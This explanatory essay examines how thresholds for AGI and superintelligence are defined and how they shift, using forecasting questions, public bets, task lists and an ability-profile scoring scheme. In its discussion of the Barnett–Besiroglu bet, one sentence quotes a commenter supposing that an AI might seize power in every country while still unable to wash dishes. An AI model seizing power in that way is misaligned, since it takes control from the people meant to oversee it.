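# Defining the thresholds for AGI and superintelligence, and how the definitions shift

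## What an AGI threshold is and who needs one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the same breadth of ability as a person. Such a system could work on tax law, chemistry or planning a house move, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that outdoes the best humans, or humanity as a whole, at nearly all cognitive work. Neither term has an agreed test. A threshold is the point at which somebody will say that a system has become AGI or ASI, and people have put that point in very different places. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, gave no definition, test or standard of evidence when they said in September 2026 that AGI was here.

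### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security, where few people noticed it. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, quotes his definition in a briefing called *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*. He meant systems that equal or beat the human brain "in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation.

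It arrived a second time by email. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Someone pointed out Gubrud's paper to Goertzel a few years afterwards. (Goertzel dates the book to 2005; others give 2006.)

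The editors also considered "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using for much the same thing. But Goertzel thought it needlessly rude to imply that a program like the chess champion Deep Blue was weak. "Strong AI" also had a settled meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists believe IQ tests measure.

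Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, describes how AI research began with the goal of building a thinking machine and drifted in the 1970s and 1980s towards special-purpose programs for particular problems. He writes that many of the people who adopted the name AGI saw it as simply the original AI, with a G added to distinguish it from the rest of the field. About 40 of them met at a workshop in 2006, when they still had not agreed on a definition.

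Much of the trouble in defining AGI comes from the word "general". Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that they meant a system with the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience", not one able to solve every kind of problem. Many people now use the word for a system that can solve whatever humans can solve. A machine that knew nothing but could learn anything would be general in Wang and Goertzel's sense, but it would not meet the popular definition until somebody had taught it.

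In George Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence or consciousness. A system's generality is separate from its level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) were barely articulate but, in his view, already general. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about the machines and still disagree about whether AGI arrived years ago or has yet to arrive, only because they differ on whether the word includes a level of ability. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

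### Concept, operationalisation, threshold

Human-level general ability is a vague concept, though most people grasp it well enough to talk about it. An operationalisation is a rule that turns the concept into something a person can check, such as "give the system these forty tasks and compare its scores with those of this sample of adults". The threshold is the cut-off on that rule, such as passing thirty of the forty tasks or scoring above the median adult on all of them.

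The legal age of adulthood has the same three parts. The concept is maturity, the ability to judge one's own interests and answer for one's acts. A polling clerk can't measure that, so the law uses age instead, and most countries set the cut-off at eighteen. The rule survives because age is easy to check, treats everyone alike and follows maturity closely enough for the purpose, even though judgement doesn't change overnight and some sixteen-year-olds are more sensible than some thirty-year-olds. The cut-off can also vary with the purpose without implying confusion about what an adult is. Most American states let people drive at sixteen, vote at eighteen and buy alcohol at twenty-one.

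A precise rule can thus help people apply a vague concept, such as AGI, without fully defining it. Someone who bet against AGI can consistently accept that a system has met the bet's written conditions, pay the bet, and still deny that the system is AGI.

An AGI threshold differs from an age threshold of eighteen because developers can train a system towards a known test. They have strong reasons to do so, since high scores bring attention and money. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes how a score can then stop reflecting ability, either because test questions leak into the training data or because the system fits the quirks of the test. A rule that matches the concept of AGI well at first may match it poorly two years later.

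Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme, *Levels of AGI*, shows the difference between changing a rule and changing a cut-off. Its rule is to compare a system with skilled adults across most tasks. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the cut-offs are the 50th percentile of those adults for "Competent", the 90th for "Expert", the 99th for "Virtuoso", and better than every human for "Superhuman". Reserving the name AGI for "Expert" systems would move the cut-off, while adding plumbing to the tasks would change the rule.

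### What a definition has to settle

METR's briefing reserves the term AGI for a system that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work" as well as an expert would, including complicated projects that take months. This is more exact than most one-sentence definitions, but it still has the usual gaps, which leave a good deal undefined.

Definitions of AGI differ in which humans they compare the system with. Surveys of AI researchers often use "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a system that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, contrast this with a stricter standard from recent forecasting models, which requires the system to equal or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated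 adult as its standard. Beating the median adult at reading chest X-rays is almost no achievement, because that adult cannot read them at all, but beating the median radiologist is a large one. Even after choosing a group, researchers have to test its members, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes much further, arguing that "human-level" cannot ground a theoretical definition of AGI at all. Nobody has fixed the comparison group, the range of tasks, the way to combine the results or the resources allowed, and human skill is itself an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. This objection seems right about the phrase "human-level" on its own. It is much weaker against a rule for which someone has simply chosen and stated a group and a list of tasks, as a legislature sets a legal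 age at eighteen.

Defining AGI by tasks requires deciding which tasks to include and how to combine the results. OpenAI's Charter refers to "most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues note that this leaves unclear both which tasks qualify and how many make "most". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts schemes that rate a system by its lowest level across the tasks with schemes that rate it by the number and variety of tasks it has mastered. A system that excels at nine tasks and fails at the tenth would rate badly under the first kind of scheme but well under the second. Current systems are uneven in this way, so the choice of scheme can determine whether they count as AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight senses of generality in the machine-learning literature, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data, and whether the system had encountered the tasks in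 training.

Reliability gets less attention than it should. "Can do the task" might mean half the time or ninety-nine times in a hundred. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese column on why people still withhold the name AGI from GPT-6, reports that a frontier model can handle 12-hour tasks alone at a required success rate of 50 per cent, but only 70-minute tasks at 80 per cent. A definition that doesn't specify a success rate could refer to either task length.

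Cost matters in a similar way. A machine that drafted contracts as well as a good lawyer, but at fifty times the fee, would pass a test of ability and change very little in law firms. Some researchers think that needing more resources makes a machine less intelligent as well as less useful. Joscha Bach, another early member of the AGI community, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power on a simple query.

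Anyone defining AGI also has to decide what counts as one system. A company might have one model that writes software, another that predicts the shapes of proteins and a third that drives cars. Whether the collection is "general" depends on whether the definition requires a single system. Language models make this harder to decide because they can call on other programs for tasks they do poorly. Testers also run them inside a harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and instructions during a test, so a definition has to specify whether the harness is part of the system being tested.

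Definitions also differ on whether AGI must be able to do physical work. Gubrud's definition, which covers industrial and military operations, seems to include a fair amount of it. METR's definition leaves it out, so a system could qualify as AGI without being able to do physical tasks such as changing a nappy. *Defining AI Agents* describes a middle position, in which the ability to act in the physical world makes a system more general but isn't required.

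The final distinction is between feasibility, whether AI could do a job, and adoption, whether employers use it to do the job. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people put it into widely used products; and when its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. The gaps between them can be long. American factories took up electricity two to four decades before productivity gains showed across the sector, though Sarma and colleagues warn that software spreads faster. On their account, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

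METR's sentence covers the questions about the comparison group and physical work fairly well. But it gives no success rate or price, and "automates" could mean either that AI can do the work or that it actually does.

### Who needs a threshold, and for what

Forecasters need a question that a stranger can answer yes or no on some date by reading its resolution criteria (the written conditions for settling it). Sarma and colleagues argue that concrete criteria necessarily cover less than the broad idea of AGI, that narrower criteria are easier to meet, and that this probably makes the dates on forecasting platforms earlier than those in expert surveys.

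Parties to a contract need an AGI threshold that the other side cannot declare met at will. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's early agreement with Microsoft said that Microsoft's rights to later technology would end once OpenAI's board declared AGI, but it did not define AGI. A later version required an independent expert panel to check any such declaration, and in April 2026 the companies replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates.

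A regulator wants to know when a duty begins, and would rather it began too early than after the harm. That favours criteria an official can observe from outside. One candidate is the amount of computing used to train a model. Sarma and colleagues call this measure attractive because it is observable, but crude, since models trained with equal amounts can differ in ability and a developer can stay just under the line. In policy exercises run in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

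Scientists want a measurement and may not need a cut-off. They also want to be free to discard a test as soon as they see that it is bad, but a forecaster with an open question or a company with a signed contract cannot allow that. These conflicting needs cause part of the dispute over AGI. A single wording is unlikely to suit all four, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right to treat some of the disagreement as a conflict of goals and values that a better definition would not end.

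Whoever picks the rule, its quality depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers want it to measure. Age, for example, is a tolerable measure of maturity, and a better one than height. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who call the issue "external validity", give the example of benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) for "language understanding", where researchers dispute whether a high score shows any understanding. Another problem is saturation, which occurs when the best systems all score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Saturation alone does not show whether the systems have the ability in question.

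Both problems give people honest reasons to replace a test, but both can also be used as excuses for moving the goalposts, which means changing a standard when a machine has met it or is about to. Moving the goalposts is closely related to the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. Grading AGI by level helps a little. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits DeepMind's levels with making a simple yes-or-no switch harder, but notes that no procedure governs how the levels or the benchmarks behind them may change, so revisions are left to DeepMind's discretion.

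People have approached a workable standard for AGI in five main ways. Some list tasks in advance and count AGI as reached when a system has done them all. Others divide human cognition into separate abilities and test whether a system matches people on all of them. A third group, following the AI researcher François Chollet, measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks. A fourth defines AGI by the work that AI can take over, or by the profit and growth that follow. The fifth would replace the single threshold with separate ones for specific abilities, or set none.

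## Defining AGI by a fixed list of tasks

The simplest way to check whether a system is AGI is to test it on a list of tasks written in advance. Forecasters and people making bets favour such lists because they have to decide the outcome on a known date, even if no one has worked out what intelligence is by then.

There is a strong case for using a fixed list, because two people with opposite theories of the mind can still agree that a program has completed a task such as exploring 24 rooms of a video game. Since the list is set beforehand, an enthusiast can't count an impressive demonstration of something that isn't on it, and a sceptic can't decide afterwards that a listed task never had anything to do with intelligence. Other people can also reuse the list. *A bet for Samo Burja* offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, and used an existing forecasting question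 as the standard.

A dated list also lets outsiders check an accusation of moving the goalposts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was among those who criticised Jensen Huang for announcing AGI without defining it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accused Marcus of shifting the debate himself, from a 2025 definition he had helped to write to ten tasks from a bet. But Marcus had published the tasks in December 2024, before that definition appeared, so he can't have invented them to exclude GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that Huang was praising. Forrester's complaint that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI is stronger.

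### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and earn points for accuracy. People often quote two of its questions as forecasts of AGI, and each uses a list of four items as its criteria.

The easier list began in January 2020 as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. By March 2023 the question had a more modest title, preserved in Our World in Data's copy, *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), but the four items were the same. A typical college-educated person should find all four easy, whereas the tasks on the harder list, for the "first general AI system", need only be achievable by some humans.

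| List | What the system must do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed |
| Weakly general | Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd test, such as WinoGrande | Probably met |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the full maths section of an SAT from about 2015–2020, reading images of the pages | Probably met |
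| Weakly general | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and normal controls, exploring all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours' play | No known demonstration |
| First general | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio | No known demonstration |
| First general | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions | No known demonstration |
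| First general | Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects | Almost certainly met |
| First general | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark with its first answer | Unclear |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. A Winograd problem contains an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy.

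Both questions require a single "unified" system, integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or name the objects it sees in a game. The easier question can be settled by a direct demonstration or by a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system could meet the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing vote on it. On the harder question, such a panel can also decide without waiting for a demonstration or a developer's statement. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the qualifying system, which may be well before anyone agrees that it qualified.

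The only recent published tally of the easier list comes from Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), a thin summary of a post on X, he judged in February that three of the four items were done. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd item, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with a weak Turing test, which left only the Atari game.

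Mollick's count is generous. GPT-3 fell well short of 90 per cent on WinoGrande, though later models are far stronger. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the Loebner item as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, so passing an easier Turing test may not be enough. Mollick also credited three different models, but the question requires one system to do everything.

The nearest thing to a success on the Atari game is a hobbyist's experiment with a much more modern one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how Astra finished the three-dimensional puzzle game for $571 at list prices. The controlling software paused the game whenever the model was thinking, and gave the model the character's position as well as screenshots. Metaculus's phrase "the equivalent of" 100 hours might well allow for the pausing,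 but the position data would break the Atari item's rule that only visual input is permitted.

Metaculus has also edited both lists while people were forecasting on them. The easier one originally barred systems that had trained on ten or more SAT exams, but no longer does. The harder one used to require at least 75 per cent in every MMLU subject as well as the 90 per cent average. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site, still has the older wording. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, which preserves the Metaculus page from February 2026, includes only the average requirement.

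Dropping the 75 per cent rule was reasonable, because some of MMLU's subject tests, especially virology, contain many wrong answer keys, and a system could fail one by answering correctly. Still, both edits made the questions easier to satisfy. Manifold says it will settle its copy by "the same criteria" as Metaculus, but it lists criteria that Metaculus no longer uses.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

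The ten tasks that Forrester complained about come from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that AI would win if it could do eight of these by that date:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters.
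2. Read a new novel and answer similar questions reliably, including about what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, or by talking with a non-expert.
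7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can verify.

Marcus and Brundage judged that ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, that two need an expert, and that four would challenge the most proficient humans. They left out physical tasks from Marcus's earlier lists, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

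If AI completes eight of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. Both promised in a footnote to donate their sums regardless of the outcome, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

A panel that the two men choose together will decide the outcome, with broad discretion and as many months as it needs. It will judge whether AI could feasibly do each task with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so AI could pass a task that no company had attempted. Some tailoring is allowed, but the ten tasks must not require ten completely separate systems.

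Marcus and Brundage have since amended the terms. The obituaries must now match those in the New York Times for length and quality. The mathematics task became easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The AI must still convert 20 papers out of 20, but only papers whose proofs rely on theorems that are already in libraries of machine-readable mathematics or require only a little reading beyond them. The limit on that reading is still marked "TBA". They also added a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. The changes don't look like moving the goalposts, because both sides accepted them publicly with all or most of the three years remaining.

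### A bet that ended early

An older bet shows how a list can change someone's mind. In April 2022 a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, gave a more than 30 per cent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Two researchers, Barnett and Besiroglu, thought this was strongly overstated and offered to bet against it in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They bet that no more than one of seven listed events would happen, at even odds for the period up to the start of 2026 or at 3:1 in their own favour up to 2030. Two people accepted.

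| Event | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI scores above 80% in every MMLU subject | Unclear, partly because of the wrong answer keys |
| A single training run uses more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | No settled public estimate |
| AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, without a calculator | Very probably met |
| AI solves over 80% of competition-level APPS problems with its first answer | Unclear |
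| AI earns a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot washes dishes and puts them away, reliably and at near-human speed | No known demonstration on these terms |
| Tesla's self-driving makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | No known report on these terms |

Matthew Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu in December of that year. Barnett's concession was announced as "early", and judging by the list, he was right to concede. Two of the listed events were enough to lose the bet. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 Olympiad, the gold-medal standard. A system that can do that should have little trouble with MATH.

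Barnett later wrote that the bet had been a bad one even for someone who expected slow progress, because guessing scores 25 per cent on MMLU, so 80 per cent did not indicate much competence. By then he had moved towards shorter timelines.

It is less clear what the result implies about AGI. One of the pair had replied to a critic that the conditions fell "well short of AGI". They had meant the tasks to be easy for any system near AGI, so failure would be strong evidence against AGI, but success would be only weak evidence for it. This overstates what failure on some of the tasks would show, since, as a commenter pointed out, an AI might seize power in every country and still be unable to wash the dishes.

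A more personal list turned out better for the optimists. In Manifold's *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?*, a user listed ten tasks and promised to resolve the question once a single AI could do more than five of them. The tasks included writing machine-learning code, tutoring at the level of a PhD student, giving better therapy than the user's own therapist, turning papers into podcasts worth hearing, and writing stories the user would willingly finish. At the time, GPT-4 was useful for coding and therapy but did not meet the user's standard for either.

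The user declared it met in November 2025, citing music recommendations, creative writing, an improved physiotherapy routine, help with turning bullet points into prose, and a new peer-review service. The podcasts were still not good enough, and the writing assistance was borderline. This wasn't a careful test. Half the evidence is a sentence or two about someone's habits, and the peer-review service may not fit the requirement for an individual AI. But under the list's original terms the user was the only judge, and by that standard, set in advance, they got what they had called AGI.

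### How the combining rule sets the date

A list needs a rule for combining its items, and the rule can matter more than most of the items. Suppose each task independently has an 80 per cent chance of being done by some date. The chance that all four tasks on a list are done is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. The chance that at least eight of ten are done is 68 per cent, which is the sum of the chances for exactly eight (30 per cent), exactly nine (27) and all ten (11). But if all the tasks depend on a single breakthrough, so that either all are done or none are, the chance is 80 per cent for both lists.

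The tasks on real lists are partly correlated. A better general model helps with novels, legal briefs and exam questions, but assembling a model car also depends on robot hands. A forecaster who gives 80 per cent to each of Metaculus's four items and to the question as a whole is assuming that a system will pass either all four or none. If the items were independent, each would need about 95 per cent for the whole to reach 80.

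Independence can instead raise the chance of meeting a threshold when only a few events are required. If seven events each have a 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least two happen is 67 per cent if they are independent and 30 per cent if they all happen or fail together. Barnett and Besiroglu could therefore have thought each of their seven events unlikely and still have made a bad bet. If the events were independent, an even-odds bet put them at a disadvantage once each event had a chance of about 23 per cent.

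If a list requires k out of n tasks, AI reaches the threshold on the day it completes its k-th task, no matter how early it completed the easy ones or how long the rest take. By Mollick's count, models released in 2020, 2023 and 2025 completed three of the four Metaculus items. A threshold of three would have put "weakly general AI" in early 2025. The actual threshold requires all four, so its date depends only on the remaining item, a 1984 video game.

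In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one bettor chose "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the single-system rule. It is hard to predict which item will be the exception. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) reasonably picked the Turing test as the hardest of the four, because it was the only one with an opponent trying to make the machine fail.

Allowing some failures, as Marcus and Brundage do, protects a list against one or two outliers. But three of their ten tasks are similar: the Pulitzer books, the Oscar screenplays and the Nobel discoveries. An AI that did only the other seven would be one short of the eight required, so Brundage can't win, and the threshold can't be reached, until AI does at least the easiest of those three.

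This makes his odds look bold. Staking $20,000 against $2,000 makes financial sense only if he is at least 91 per cent sure of winning. If the ten tasks are independent, that means about an 89 per cent chance of success on each. When 54 forecasters had answered Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, they gave him a 17 per cent chance of winning.

### Training for the list

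Developers can train for a public list of tasks, so a system could pass without being general if it did the listed tasks and little else. To guard against this, Barnett and Besiroglu excluded any result where test questions had been in the training data, and Metaculus limited how many SAT exams the training data could include. Outsiders can't easily enforce either rule because companies seldom publish what they trained on.

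Secret tasks work better. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, describes a set of games, each beaten by at least one human, whose makers released 21 and held back the rest so that AI systems could not train on them. However, outsiders have to trust whoever holds the secret, which removes part of a list's appeal. A sensible compromise is to publish the type of task and the marking scheme, and hide only the examples. Some lists already come close to this because they use new material, unlike an old SAT paper. Marcus and Brundage specify new films, novels and games, and the Mathematical Olympiad writes new problems every year.

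Requiring one system to do every task also helps, though a language model that calls on specialist programs may technically meet that rule while defeating its purpose. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a set of ten forecasts on which the author later marked progress, takes a different approach in its video-game item, which allows "no special fine-tuning" (extra training for the task) and only a generic harness.

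Cost limits close another loophole, in which a company passes a test by spending huge sums on a task that a person does for a few dollars. On a Manifold question about ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, a commenter noted that OpenAI's o3 model had passed the required 85 per cent but far exceeded the permitted cost, and thought that the answer should be no. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent on a hidden set of tasks, at a cost of $26,000. Metaculus's two lists have no cost limit. The Marcus–Brundage bet sets an explicit but high one. A system that needed $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work before it could write obituaries would still meet it.

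### Broken items and the return of judgement

The tasks on a fixed list can also become harder to test over time. The Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest, last ran in 2019, and nobody ever won its silver award, so there is no winning transcript to compare a new system with. The College Board has replaced the paper SAT with a digital one, so no new exams of the listed kind will appear, and the old ones circulate online. Metaculus's link to the Ferrari kit now leads to an archived page. APPS still exists, but laboratories rarely report scores on it, so a system may have been good enough for years without anyone testing it.

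Metaculus prepared for some of this by accepting "sufficiently similar" demonstrations, which keeps the question usable but requires somebody to decide what is similar. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports principles for prizes, proposed by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, that contain the same tension. Judges should choose winners by the spirit of the rules, yet the criteria should be absolute and the public should be able to inspect the results. By his account, the Loebner Prize did not meet all the principles. He is right to want both flexibility and fixed criteria, but bettors will feel cheated if they lose on the spirit of a rule when its wording supports them.

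The judges have to use their own judgement to apply words such as "Pulitzer-caliber". People disagree every year about whether the Pulitzer-winning book deserved the prize, and the bet's terms don't require the judges to read blind or to mix the machine's books with human ones. The Nobel task is even harder to judge, because Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery has changed its field, and these judges will have months.

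The best reply is that judging on fixed terms is still much better than judging without them. The two sides pick the judges together, the task can't change unless both agree, and a disagreement over whether a novel is good enough is at least about a particular novel. I expect this to work tolerably for obituaries and legal briefs, which experts assess all the time, but it will work badly for the three tasks most likely to decide the result.

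### Who chose these tasks?

Even a list with perfect items reflects somebody's choice of what matters. The Manifold user wanted podcasts and flashcards, Marcus cares about films and novels, and a nurse or a farmer would write a different list. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a user asked whether the system that satisfies the harder Metaculus list will deserve the name AGI. Traders put the chance that the list is too weak at 76 per cent, though there were only a handful of them.

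*The Relativity of AGI*, a January 2026 paper, states this worry mathematically. Under its definition, whether a system is AGI always depends on a family of tasks, a distribution (the weight each task gets), a scoring method and a budget, as well as on the system itself. The paper sets nine conditions. The breadth condition requires the system to reach the pass mark with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn at random from the distribution, where δ is the failure rate the definition allows.

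A short proof shows that whether a system counts as AGI depends on how the tasks are weighted. If the pass mark lies between a system's scores on two tasks, the system qualifies when the task it does well gets all the weight and fails when the other does. The proof is correct, but nobody would call a single task a test of generality. It doesn't establish whether two reasonable collections of tasks would give different verdicts, which is what someone drafting a list needs to know.

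The paper also argues that AGI status is fragile, because "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy it. But the theorem covers only changes larger than δ, and a very small change can disqualify only a system that barely meets the standard. For example, if a definition tolerates failure on 5 per cent of tasks and a system fails on 2 per cent, moving 1 per cent of the weight onto a task the system can't do raises its failure rate to just under 3 per cent, so it still qualifies. The impossible task would need slightly more than 3 per cent of the weight to disqualify it.

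If a system has to reach a given average score under every possible weighting of a finite list of tasks, it has to reach that score on its worst task, because one possible weighting puts all the weight on that task. An all-or-nothing list such as Metaculus's therefore avoids any argument about weights. People can argue only about which tasks belong on the list, and adding a single difficult task can delay the date when a system counts as AGI by years.

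Overall, the paper supports the case for lists more than it weakens it. It mainly concludes that a claim of AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, which a written list does. But a system can meet written conditions without being AGI, so a list's defenders still need a reason for choosing its tasks other than having found them impressive at the time. They might find one in the study of human intelligence, where psychologists have spent a century sorting mental abilities into kinds.

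## Defining AGI by a profile of human cognitive abilities

Some researchers would test AI systems on each of the main human mental abilities and count a system as AGI only if it matched people on all of them. Psychologists assess people with head injuries in a similar way, reporting separate results for memory, reasoning and speed, because an injury can ruin one of these and leave the rest intact. The list of abilities comes from research on people, so the researchers don't have to justify including an arbitrary task, such as assembling a model car.

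GPT-6 Astra excelled at the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, but the computer scientist Toby Walsh objects in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* (Information Age, September 2026) that they measure only a specific part of intelligence. He thinks that because AGI is general, there is probably no single test for it.

### From IQ tests to ten abilities

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *A Definition of AGI*. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety led the work, and his 32 co-authors include Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who studies the structure of intelligence. The paper defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, meaning the breadth and depth of that person's abilities. Because the standard is one person, a system doesn't need the combined expertise of every surgeon, lawyer and engineer.

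To decide which abilities such a person has, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, on which psychologists have modelled most major IQ tests. The theory came out of factor analysis, in which researchers give many people many different tests and look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an ability that all its tests measure. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

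*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from the theory. Hendrycks and his co-authors left out smell, touch and bodily movement because they wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. They also rearranged the rest, merging general with specialist knowledge and mental speed with reaction time, and splitting long-term memory into storing and retrieving. Each of the resulting ten abilities counts for 10 per cent of an "AGI score", and a system that scores 100 per cent is AGI.

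Each ability divides into smaller ones with their own points, and most have sample tasks:

- **Theory of mind (2 points, under reasoning).** Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and takes it to the till. The crisps inside are mouldy. Is she likely to know?
- **Adaptation (1 point, under reasoning).** In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the system has to work out an unstated sorting rule from simple feedback on its attempts.
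- **Meaningful memory (3 points, under long-term storage).** The user asks for a summary of the ending of a novel draft that they shared the day before.
- **Avoiding hallucination (4 points, under retrieval).** The user asks about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the system should point out that he never fought one.

*A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks rather than a dataset, and anyone can check by hand whether a system can do them, using the best tests available at the time. It uses existing datasets mostly as minimum requirements. For example, a system must score over 85 per cent on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics, to earn the points for common sense, but that score alone doesn't prove it has common sense. If a company has trained its system on the questions, the tester can rephrase them. The definition would therefore still work if a dataset were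 saturated or leaked, whereas an item on Metaculus's lists would not.

The drawback is that two careful graders can give the same system different scores. The paper accepts this and leaves readers to decide whose grading is reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that the definition also doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. It counts it as a strength that psychologists fixed the structure beforehand, because this prevents anyone from quietly dropping an ability after seeing that a favourite system lacks it. But it separates the theory from the recent choices about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify the results. The century of evidence behind CHC supports the list of abilities but not the pass marks.

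Some of those pass marks are high. To earn full points for science without partial credit, a system can get the top grade in two subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit. That grade often puts a candidate at or above about the 80th percentile of test takers, and many graduates would not reach it. The paper acknowledges that a score of 100 describes somebody who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies.

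### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

*A Definition of AGI* gives scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
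| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory, storing | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory, retrieving | Recalling fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
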